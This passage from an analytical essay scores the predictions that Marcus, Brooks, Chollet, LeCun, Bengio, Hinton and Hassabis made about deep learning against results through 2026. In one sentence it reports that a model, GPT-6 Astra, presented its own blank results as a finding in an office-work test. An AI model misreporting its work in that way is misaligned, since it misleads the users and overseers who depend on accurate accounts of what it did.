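The concerns marked "resolved" are all about language and common sense. In 2018 recurrent networks were still the usual choice for text, and they did badly on sentences whose structure differed from their training examples. Marcus thought the problem was fundamental, because a network receives a sentence as a flat sequence of words and has only inadequate proxies for the sentence's structure. Transformers also receive a flat sequence, but they learn enough about structure to write long programs, which one misplaced bracket can stop from running.

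He was more wrong about everyday knowledge. He thought questions like the one about the salad showed that AGI would need "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside deep learning, and as far as he knew, nobody had tried such questions on a network. He also wrote that no training set would cover how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, but one made from a large part of everything people have written did.

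Other concerns have shrunk without disappearing. Marcus thought networks had no mechanism for learning a word from its definition. A current model can use "schmister" correctly after reading one definition, but it needs trillions of words of training first. In 2017 two researchers added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Today's models are rarely misled by such crude additions. They can also play unfamiliar games, though often less well than the best people. Companies still freeze a model's weights after training, so it learns about later events only by searching the web or reading what someone gives it.

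Building a product on a neural network has become much easier, but nobody can guarantee how the network will behave in conditions it wasn't tested in. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes a growing market for software meant to keep language models under control, including one company that advertises its software on San Francisco buses.

Marcus's complaints about transparency and trust still apply almost unchanged. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a network represents, but they usually can't explain why it gave a particular answer, and nobody has found a general defence against inputs designed to fool it. In Epoch AI's test of office work, GPT-6 Astra presented its own blank results as a finding, the kind of error Marcus has warned about for years.

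Pearl made the complaint about causation famous in a May 2018 interview with *Quanta Magazine*, where he said that all the impressive achievements of deep learning amounted to "just curve fitting". His reason was mathematical. The same observations often fit several causal stories equally well, so a learner that only observes can't work out what would happen if somebody intervened, unless it also has causal assumptions or the results of experiments. But people who had already done the experiments wrote much of the text that language models train on, and they described the causes in it. Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that this gives the models a way around this limit. His remark is still right about learning from raw observations, but it was a poor guide to what large networks would be able to do.

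### Beyond the training data

Marcus thought most of the ten concerns had one underlying cause, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever binary number they received, but showed them only even numbers. They returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, giving 14 for 15, for example. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had learned only to keep that output off. Adding layers didn't help. He concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them, and that AGI would need a different kind of solution for this reason "more than any other".

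A small network trained in the same way today would make the same mistake. A language model returns 15 because it has seen odd numbers and copying in many contexts. So perhaps nobody solved the problem, and companies made the training data so broad that little was left outside it. Marcus had allowed for this in principle, writing that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". If nobody did solve the problem, his diagnosis was right, but he underestimated how well networks would do with a finite amount of text.

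That can't be the whole explanation, since no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Sutskever complained in 2025 that models generalise much worse than people, which suggests that part of the problem Marcus described remains.

His clearest mistake was to underestimate how much networks could learn by predicting unlabelled data. In 2018 he discussed an approach LeCun favoured, training networks to predict the next frame of unlabelled video. He thought it useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Five months later OpenAI published GPT-1, which applied the same idea to text, and its successors learned to make open-ended inferences.

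Marcus also proposed four challenges that would show real progress. A system should answer open-ended questions about any text or video, reason about school science, apply what it learned in one game to another, and control a robot that builds things such as IKEA shelves from the instructions. Language models can handle the science and the questions about text, and they are at least close on video. General-purpose models now play many games, although nobody seems to have run his exact test of transfer. No system can yet control a robot that builds things from instructions as he described.

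Whether Marcus's main thesis was right depends on what counts as "other techniques". In 2018 he described deep learning, as people mostly used it, as a way of classifying patterns, and he treated reinforcement learning as something engineers combine with it. If reinforcement learning counts as another technique, the thesis looks right, but Sutskever and other believers in deep learning were using it too and would have agreed. They disputed the version in which AGI needs symbolic reasoning in a separate part of the system. That version is still unresolved, but there is evidence against it, since trained networks acquired most of the abilities that were supposed to require symbols.

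### Marcus's report card

Marcus has a different view of his record. In March 2022 he wrote *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* for the magazine *Nautilus*, and exactly two years later he graded it in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He reviewed about twenty passages, marked none wrong and judged the article "right on the money".

Most of the passages he marked "still true" describe the present, such as the statement that deep learning systems often make stupid errors. They were true, but someone who expected very fast progress could have agreed with nearly all of them. At least one grade was too high, because he wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

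Marcus didn't grade the article's title, although he suspects that most people read nothing else. He said only that he would soften it slightly. ChatGPT came out eight months after the article and GPT-4 a year after it, so on any ordinary reading the title was wrong. Marcus says the article was really about why scaling would not be enough for general intelligence, and on that question he has done much better. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 came from a new kind of training, with no improvement in predicting text, which is what a critic of scale alone would have hoped to see.

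### Whether Claude Code is a hybrid

Marcus made a bolder claim in April 2026, after a leak of the source code for the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* called the product neurosymbolic and a "massive vindication" of what he had been saying for 25 years.

The argument is that Claude Code is the biggest advance since the language model, and that IF-THEN rules, not scaling, are what make it better. Its core is 3,167 lines of conventional code, made up largely of these rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. Such rules are classical symbolic AI. On this account, Anthropic wrote them because a language model alone is too erratic to trust with patterns that have to be right, and the field has therefore arrived at the hybrid he recommended.

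The weakest step is counting IF-THEN rules as symbolic AI. Nearly every computer program contains such rules, including the programs that ran the purest neural networks of 2018. If they are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, every neural network in commercial use has always been neurosymbolic, and nobody was disagreeing with Marcus. One of his supporters commented under the post that even GPT-3 had a filter that looked for forbidden strings of text. The commenter meant this as further evidence for Marcus, but if a text filter is enough to make GPT-3 neurosymbolic, the label now excludes very little.

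Marcus's earlier proposal, from 2018, was more specific. He wanted to join deep learning, for perception, to symbolic systems, for inference and abstraction. He compared the two with the parts of the brain that process sensory input and the parts that work at a higher level. Claude Code reverses these roles. The network infers what the user wants, plans the change and writes the program, while the rules handle such things as permissions, errors and the order of operations. Marcus's 2018 examples of promising work also differed from Claude Code. They included networks that learned to use an external memory or to carry out discrete program steps, and Amodei co-authored one of those papers.

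Marcus's texts from 2020 help him somewhat more. In *The Next Decade in AI* he counted loosely joined systems as hybrids, such as OpenAI's Rubik's cube robot hand, in which a conventional algorithm chose the moves and a network controlled the fingers. By his definition, then, a hybrid did not need symbols inside the network. But the algorithm did the reasoning, and he also called for explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world in the same essay. He now calls the neurosymbolic part only the starting point and expects the rest to follow.

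He has better examples than Claude Code. When a model writes a short program to answer a question and then runs it, the program does part of the inference. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is a hybrid by any definition. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from a geometry problem, and if that doesn't solve the problem, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram.

DeepMind's next results are the most direct evidence on whether such a hybrid is necessary. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and AlphaGeometry's successor. A year later it reached gold-medal standard with a version of its general language model, Gemini, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language with no symbolic engine. Symbolic checkers are still very useful for research-level proofs that are too long for people to check, but DeepMind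 turned out not to need a symbolic component for hard problems of olympiad length.

### Separating the model from the harness

An experiment could test Marcus's claim that Claude Code is good because of its symbolic part. Researchers would run several models of different ages in each of several harnesses, from a bare loop that only passes commands to the computer up to the full Claude Code, with the same tasks and budget each time. If he is right, a better harness should greatly improve an old model, and a new model in the bare loop should gain little. One of the harnesses should keep all the tools but drop as many of the rules as possible. Otherwise the experiment would mostly show that models need tools to open and edit files, which is already known.

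Nobody seems to have published the full set of combinations for Claude Code. Partial results exist for SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix real problems in open-source software. In 2024 the Princeton researchers who built a harness called SWE-agent tested GPT-4 Turbo with different harnesses on a set of 300 problems. It fixed 11% with a plain command line and 18% with commands the researchers designed for the model.

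The SWE-bench team has also tested many models in the same simple harness of about a hundred lines. On a different set of 500 problems, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o solved about 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, solved about 74%. The two sets of problems aren't equally hard, so the comparison is rough. Still, the better harness raised the success rate by about two thirds, while the better model more than tripled it with hardly any symbolic machinery around it. This is strong evidence against the claim that coding agents improved because of their rules rather than their models.

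### Marcus on the Riemann hypothesis

Two days after Alpöge released his proof, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI had arrived. He gave much of the credit to Alpöge, who had guided the work for months, and to Lean and its library Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people formalised over several years. He thought current AI could not have done it alone. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive feat that led to little else.

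Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but other results needed much less of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus also called the proof inelegant at 250,000 pages. The day after Marcus's post, Alpöge said that this number had been a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The real length is about 60,000 pages, which is still not elegant. Marcus also had a point that nobody has drawn general lessons from the proof yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

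The comparison with Deep Blue is much less convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers letters. The special-purpose parts, Lean and Mathlib, prove very little without the model.

Marcus's best argument is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other work, because a computer can check a formal proof but can't check a business plan or a diagnosis in the same way. He says he predicted this in 2024, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that models do better at clearly defined jobs than at jobs that call for judgement. The argument is a good reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, but it has little to do with whether a system contains symbols.

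### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks did more than anyone else in the debate to make his predictions easy to score. On January 1, 2018, he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He marked each prediction "NET" (no earlier than a given year), "BY" (by a given year) or "NIML" (not in my lifetime).

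In the row most important for the future of deep learning, Brooks predicted the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that somebody would already be working on it and that papers about it already existed. A reader called Yann, apparently LeCun, objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. He wrote that steam engines might disappear, but the whole idea of a thermal engine would not. Brooks replied that he hadn't meant that the idea of deep learning would go away. He expected the hype around it to burst and something different to become the new "poster child" for AI.

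The meaning of the row changed in his later reviews. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) saw no candidates and dismissed GPT-3 as a mirage that would never be part of a serious product. A year later, he listed transformers and foundation models (large trained models that developers adapt to many uses) among the things exciting people, but complained that every candidate so far came out of deep learning. He wrote that if that was all he got, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself a bad grade.

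After ChatGPT arrived, Brooks said in January 2024 that large language models were the next big thing and that his prediction had come true. He repeats this verdict in the 2026 review, noting that *Attention Is All You Need* had appeared before he made the prediction. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the next big thing would be language models.

But language models are deep learning, and the same review describes them as built on deep networks with many more layers. By his own 2022 standard, he should have given himself the bad grade. His reply to Yann is a better defence, because investors and students did stop saying "deep learning" and start saying "large language models" and "generative AI". The prediction was right about fashion, but whether something beyond deep learning will arrive stays open until the end of 2027, with the evidence against it. A lot can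 change in AI in a year, but no rival method is close to taking over.

Brooks himself no longer expects a replacement for deep learning soon. In 2025 he predicted that researchers would try several alternatives to today's neural networks, with no clear winner by 2036. He thinks displacing current methods will take much longer than that.

In another row, Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. He scored this as correct, citing a headline in *The Economist*, "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in", but that headline is about AI's limitations, not the end of deep learning. *MIT Technology Review* provided better evidence in January 2019, when it analysed 16,625 research papers and announced that the era of deep learning was coming to an end. It's arguable whether that magazine counts as popular,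 but the prediction is close enough to being right. The release of GPT-3 in May 2020 showed that the journalists were wrong.

Brooks gave no date for the prediction that most needed one. Below his tables, he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that people do, and that it would be "point solutions for a long, long time to come". Within seven years, a single language model could translate, write programs, discuss a medical scan and solve olympiad problems. The prediction was therefore wrong about work at a computer, but it has held up well for robots. He may have been thinking mainly of robots, since he mentioned chimpanzees in the same sentence.

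Brooks deserves the credit he claims for his robotics predictions. He predicted that before 2025 no lab would demonstrate a robot that could carry a package from a vehicle into a house, and that before 2026 none would demonstrate one that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. Neither had appeared by those dates. These weren't safe predictions at the time. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks recalls a 2019 film in which a carmaker and a robot company showed a humanoid delivering a package to a doorstep.

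In the same mid-2026 post, he also scored two of his predictions as correct about eighteen months early. He had predicted that neither delivery robots of this kind nor robots that help elderly people wash or get out of bed would be in use before 2028. He is very probably right, but a scorer should wait until then.

The weakness of a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is that it can fail only if the event happens early. If robots for elderly people arrive in 2060, "NET 2028" will still be correct, but it will not have helped anyone plan for old age. Brooks is open about this and often says he was too optimistic. He is sometimes too hard on himself. He had predicted that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use by 2025, and in January 2026 he marked this as missed because language models lack a proper memory of past events. But ChatGPT has been able to save notes about its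 users since 2024, so a more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

### Chollet and the ARC test

Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Marcus quotes him saying in December 2017 that for vision and speech the field had entered "diminishing returns territory". He had made his main argument in July 2017, in an essay called *The limitations of deep learning*. He explained that a trained network is a chain of smooth geometric transformations that turn one set of numbers into another. A network can handle new inputs that are close to its training examples, which he called local generalisation. People can also handle situations very unlike any they have met, which he called extreme generalisation.

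From this he drew an unusually clear prediction that nobody could train a network to turn a description of a software product into code, even with millions of descriptions and the code engineers had written for each. He held that programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning were out of reach however much data one used. He was wrong about programming. By 2026 people routinely describe a piece of software to an agent and receive a working program. In a companion essay he expected future systems to combine networks with conventional algorithms, so he belongs with the supporters of the hybrid reading.

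Unlike most critics, Chollet then built a test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a high score at a particular skill shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising other puzzles should help very little.

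Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, have since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 again uses grids, with rules that interact. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, scored by how many moves a player needs compared with people.

| Version | System | Date of result or model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first public contest | 2020 | about 20% |
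| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | about 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, preview version | December 2024 | 76% to 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best models at launch | March 2025 | under 5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | about 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |

For the first five years, Chollet looked right. The program that won the 2020 contest searched through combinations of operations that its author had written by hand, and it used no neural network. It beat GPT-4o, which came out four years later and cost far more to build. Someone who believed in scale alone would have expected language models to do far better by then.

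Then o3 solved most of the first version. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that no amount of extra computing power would have got the same result from GPT-4. He guessed that o3 searches through possible solutions written in words, with the network guiding the search, much as AlphaGo searched through moves. If so, o3 used a form of the program search he had been recommending. OpenAI's researchers described o3 more simply, as a language model they had trained further with reinforcement learning.

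The two descriptions may be compatible, since a model that tries out ideas in its written working is in a sense searching. But a trained network does that searching, without a separate symbolic part controlling it. Chollet's argument against scale alone has therefore held up, but his argument that deep learning could never do such things has not.

ARC also provides the best evidence that harnesses matter. In late 2025 Poetiq, a small company, built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro write candidate solutions as programs, run them and revise them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with the harness and 31% without it. Running the programs is symbolic work in a fairly strong sense. About two months later, Google's Deep Think version of Gemini 3 scored about 85%.

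The first version of the test lasted five years, the second eleven months and the third about six months. Chollet has said that AGI will be here when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Such tasks are getting harder to find among puzzles on a screen, but carrying a parcel up an unfamiliar staircase still qualifies.

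## Scoring deep learning researchers who expected missing ideas

Some of the people who built deep learning doubted that it was enough. Between 2016 and 2019, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis all argued in public that the field lacked at least one basic idea. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and still runs it. They mostly expected the answer to come from research on neural networks, whereas Marcus wanted to bring in symbols from outside. Each of the four described what was missing, so a scorer can check whether it arrived, proved unnecessary or is still missing.

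### LeCun's cake

LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in a keynote at the NIPS conference in December 2016. The bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. The icing was supervised learning, which uses examples that people have labelled, and the cherry was reinforcement learning. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes the comparison.

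A month later, LeCun (2017) explained the proportions in *A Path to AI* by how much information the machine has to predict. A reward carries a few bits, and only for some examples. A human label carries between 10 and 10,000 bits, while the next frames of a video carry millions and need no labelling. LeCun thought very large networks could learn enough only from a source that rich, and he called predictive learning "the missing link" to common sense.

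Pretraining on text fits this description well, because the next word in a document serves as the right answer and nobody has to label anything. ChatGPT's developers combined the three layers in LeCun's order, starting with text prediction, then adding sample answers written by people, then rewards. The abstract of the keynote, *Predictive Learning*, lists images, videos and text as the raw data to learn from. One of his slides illustrated common sense with a Winograd schema, a kind of pronoun puzzle. Two years later, GPT-2 set a record on these puzzles after training only to predict text.

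By February 2019, the month GPT-2 came out, LeCun was calling the bulk of the cake "self-supervised learning". He told a conference that the next AI revolution would be neither supervised nor purely reinforced, and that the future was "self-supervised learning with massive amounts of data and very large networks". He was right. Although he is usually listed as a doubter, he described the route to today's systems better than most of the believers did. Many well-informed people disagreed with him at the time. DeepMind researchers had answered his first cake with a picture of one covered in cherries, and Sutskever, who believed in deep learning much more openly, was most excited about self-play.

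He was less accurate about the details. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he hadn't expected the method to succeed mainly in language. He had spent at least ten years on predicting video because he believed that a system that could do video could do everything. Text turned out to be much easier because the number of words is limited, so a network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible video frame, and a network that simply minimises its error predicts a blurry average of the plausible futures. In 2017 LeCun's remedy was adversarial training, in which one network makes predictions and a second learns to distinguish them from real data. Language models don't use adversarial training, and LeCun now works on something else.

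Text also carries far less information than his argument seemed to require. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each prediction carried at most 16 bits, and a full passage of 2,048 tokens carried at most about 32,000. That is much closer to his figure for human labels than to the one for video. Reinforcement learning, the cherry in his analogy, has also become more important. OpenAI's o1 gained more from it than GPT-4.5 did from much more pretraining.

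### The dispute over world models

LeCun doesn't accept that language models fulfil his idea. He had also claimed in 2016 that a machine needs a predictive model of the world to plan. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 lecture in which he defined a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. He told the audience that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions.

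There is evidence on both sides, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, treats the question as contested. The best-known experiment in favour used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal values, and when they altered those values, the network chose moves that suited the altered position.

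An experiment with taxi routes suggests the opposite. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist, and they did much worse when the researchers forced detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites this fragility as one reason to say that language models are often reactive rather than truly predictive. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) discusses the possibility that a network may also represent a situation correctly but be unable to use the representation later.

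These experiments used small networks and narrow tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which someone could recover from the agent's choices. LeCun is therefore right that a general agent needs a world model. But the theorem doesn't imply that engineers must build one in, because training an agent to succeed at enough different goals would produce one anyway. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to environments that involve chance.

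The theorem turns the dispute into a question about performance in each domain. Coding agents finish long and varied jobs, so they very probably have a usable model of how software behaves. Some researchers already use language models as world models in LeCun's sense. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes AI experiments while another, with fixed weights, predicts their results from records of earlier experiments. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains why this can work. If observations and actions are both written as tokens, predicting the next token includes predicting what follows an action.

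LeCun's case is much stronger for the physical world. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese report on his October talk in Seoul, he accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics. He pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. This claim is narrower than the one he made at Brown, and the slow progress in robotics supports it.

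He has also staked his career on it. LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, to build world models. The company's main method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA contains an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers. It learns to predict one input's list from another's, instead of predicting every pixel or word, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. Giving every input the same list would make prediction trivial, so the training has to keep the lists spread out.

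*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) provides some evidence that this is more efficient. Balestriero and LeCun trained a small text encoder on pairs of texts describing the same scene. They then compared it with an image model that had never seen any text, checking whether the two agreed on which of 1,024 image–text pairs were most alike. On average, the encoder and the image model shared 18.4% of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger. A next-word predictor trained on the same texts as the encoder needed 42 times as many examples to reach the same agreement.

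This is a good result for efficiency, but even the winner agreed with the image model on fewer than two neighbours in ten. The comparison involved no planning, and Balestriero and LeCun note that their theory doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, which are the ones LeCun needs. The comparison also shows that larger language models agree more with the image model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models learn nothing about the world.

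LeCun told a symposium in Seoul in October 2025 that language models "will become obsolete within five years" (Financial News, 2025). That prediction stays open until October 2030. Language models have since become far more capable and more widely used.

### Bengio's slow reasoning

Bengio (2019) argued that deep learning lacked deliberate thought in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, his NeurIPS keynote of December 11, 2019. He thought larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would not be enough, because networks needed too many examples and too many human labels, and made stupid errors. He borrowed two terms from psychology. System 1, which he labelled "Current DL", is fast, intuitive and unconscious. System 2, which he labelled "Future DL", is slow, logical, sequential and conscious, works in language, and handles planning and reasoning.

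The reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2024 match most of this description. They take longer over harder problems and work step by step in words. A scorer can't check the remaining part, which is whether they are conscious.

One might still call them a substitute, because Bengio expected the ability to come from somewhere else. The keynote abstract mentions "novel deep architectures and training frameworks". It describes attention as a key ingredient because it would let a network concentrate on a few concepts at a time, as conscious thought seems to. Bengio expected the need to reason to then push networks to form the high-level concepts that people express in language. Companies kept the transformer, which is built from attention, and changed the training. The high-level concepts had already come mostly from human text. So Bengio was right about attention and the need for new training,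 but new architectures have not been necessary so far.

LeCun defines System 2 more strictly, as using a world model to search for actions that lead to a goal. He says that a pure language model does no search, and he regards producing many answers and picking the best as a very primitive form of search. But a reasoning model can also try an approach, detect that it fails and go back, within a single chain of thought. That seems to count as search, even if searching in words is less efficient than the method LeCun prefers.

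The benefits Bengio wanted are a better test of whether trained reasoning is the idea he asked for or a substitute. Three days after the keynote, in *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*, he listed what deep learning still needed to reach human-level AI, including higher-level cognition and generalisation to situations unlike the training data. Reasoning models have clearly brought the first and helped with the second, though not enough to satisfy Sutskever in late 2025. They have not obviously reduced the number of examples a network needs. Trained reasoning therefore looks like the idea Bengio asked for, with fewer side benefits than he hoped.

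### Hinton and backpropagation

Hinton made the most radical proposal. He co-authored the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous, but in September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it and said, "My view is throw it all away and start again." The Axios report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), also says that other scientists at the conference still saw a core role for the method. Very little of deep learning would have survived without backpropagation. MIT Technology Review quotes the psychologist Jonathan Cohen as saying that "literally everything" in deep learning is based on it.

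The remark seems to combine the opinion that the brain doesn't learn by backpropagation with the opinion that AI needs a different method to make much more progress. Hinton repeated the first opinion in a later interview with the investment firm Radical Ventures, and it may well be true. The second can be scored as a hedged prediction, because Axios reported that he thought entirely new methods would probably have to be invented.

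As far as anyone outside the labs knows, companies have trained every leading model since then with backpropagation. No replacement has arrived, and so far nobody has needed one. Sutskever, Hinton's former student, defended the method at MIT less than five months later, and his view has held up much better than Hinton's so far.

Hinton judged some other ideas more accurately. He told VentureBeat at NeurIPS 2018 that he expected future systems to learn mostly without labels. He also praised transformers, then eighteen months old, because in them a group of neurons can send its result to the groups that can use it. He was less impressed by reinforcement learning, whose reward signals he called "wimpy". These signals still carry little information, since a model may write thousands of words and be scored only on whether the final answer was right. But the model now starts with everything it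 learned from text, so it has much less to learn from the reward.

### Hassabis's half-dozen breakthroughs

In an interview with TechRepublic, which Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018) quotes, Hassabis said that deep learning was "definitely not enough to solve AI". He regarded it as one component, to go with perhaps "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs". People often date this view to the conference, but the TechRepublic interview came before the VentureBeat one, in which he said only that there was "still much further to go".

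At NeurIPS, Hassabis listed the abilities he thought a human-level system would require: transfer of learning between tasks, conceptual knowledge, perhaps creativity, imagining future scenarios, planning with counterfactuals, language, and symbolic reasoning. Models can now use language, and they can reason symbolically, at least in mathematics and programming. A single model now transfers what it knows across a very wide range of tasks. Planning has improved a great deal but remains unreliable over long periods. Hassabis told TechRepublic that DeepMind was also trying to reduce the amount of data that training requires, but there has been much less progress on that.

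His estimate has come down since then. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) dates a Davos interview to January 23, 2026, and CMSWire publishes what appears to be the transcript. In it, he says AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He thinks scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but probably won't be. According to TechDefused, he also expects large foundation models to remain the core of any AGI.

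Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, is still missing from the models people use every day.

### What counts as a breakthrough

If Hassabis was consistent, four to eleven breakthroughs happened between 2018 and January 2026, but he hasn't listed them. In a transcript on the site Versolexis, he names transformers and the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo as "key breakthroughs" of the past fifteen years or so, but both already existed when he said six to twelve more were needed.

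A generous scorer could count six new ideas since 2018, and one or two more would put the total comfortably inside Hassabis's range. Researchers have pretrained networks on text at enormous scale, discovered that such networks learn from examples in a prompt, and trained them on human rankings. They have also got models to reason in writing, improved that reasoning with rewards, and turned the models into agents. A strict scorer could count none, on the grounds that all six are ways of training or using neural networks and that the main techniques are older than 2018.

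The table scores each prediction under both ways of counting.

| Prediction | Any new method that greatly extended what models can do counts | Only a method that displaced networks trained by backpropagation counts |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2016: learning from unlabelled data is the missing link | Open, with evidence in favour | Open, with evidence against |
| Hinton, 2017: AI needs to replace backpropagation | Open, with evidence against | Open, with evidence against |
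| Hassabis, 2018: six to twelve more breakthroughs | Open, with evidence in favour | Open, with evidence against |
| Bengio, 2019: deep learning needs slow reasoning | Open, with evidence in favour | Open, with evidence against |

Only the verdict on Hinton's prediction stays the same under every definition, because he specified what had to be discarded. For the other three, someone who wants to show that the doubters were right or wrong can do so by choosing a suitable definition.

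A fairer rule is to classify each advance by the system it produced. If that system still relies mainly on a network trained by gradient descent, the advance was an improvement within deep learning. Otherwise, it was a new principle. By this rule, the transformer is an improvement, and so is reinforcement learning for reasoning, because the reward only changes the direction in which training moves the weights. To count as a missing idea, an advance must also have come after the prediction. The transformer came out in June 2017, after LeCun's keynote but before the other three predictions.

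The scorer then compares the kind of advance that happened with the kind each researcher asked for. LeCun and Bengio got the improvements within deep learning that they asked for, but Hinton didn't get the new principle he wanted. Hassabis said how many advances were needed but not what kind, so his number can't be scored, although his list of abilities has held up well.

LeCun could fairly object that this rule is too coarse. A JEPA is also a network trained by gradients, so if JEPAs replaced language models, that would count under the rule as another success for deep learning, and the score would not show that he had been right about the route. The rule covers only whether the paradigm survived, so predictions about the route need a separate score.

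### How far this camp disagreed with the believers

On the same-paradigm reading, LeCun and Bengio count as believers. Bengio labeled the part he thought was missing "Future DL". LeCun had already argued in a 2016 lecture abstract, *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, that common sense would come from training very large deep learning systems on unannotated data. Their views are hard to distinguish from Sutskever's, who in his 2018 lecture also expected the missing ideas to turn up within neural networks.

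Hassabis is harder to classify because he called deep learning one component and wanted to build systems up to a "symbolic level of reasoning", which could mean a hybrid like AlphaGo or a network that learns to reason. Hinton disagreed with the believers about how to train networks, but he never suggested giving up on networks.

All four rejected the view that scale alone would be enough, and the evidence since 2024 supports them. But hardly any of the believers had claimed in writing before 2020 that scale alone would be enough. The two groups had a more practical disagreement about what to work on next. Hinton told VentureBeat that relying on vast amounts of computation "doesn't really appeal to me", and LeCun says he wasn't particularly interested in language. Eighteen months after Hinton's interview, OpenAI had built GPT-3, a language model that required vast amounts of computation.

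## Scoring the AI safety organisations by their research bets

AI safety researchers also had to decide what to work on next, and most were preparing for systems that others would build. They worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. They published few forecasts about method, but their published budgets, job advertisements and research plans can serve as forecasts up to a point.

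### What a budget reveals

Budgets have some advantages over opinions as evidence of what an organisation expected. They are dated, they commit money, and they are hard to misremember ten years later. An organisation that hires people to study neural networks for five years must see some chance that neural networks will still matter at the end of that time.

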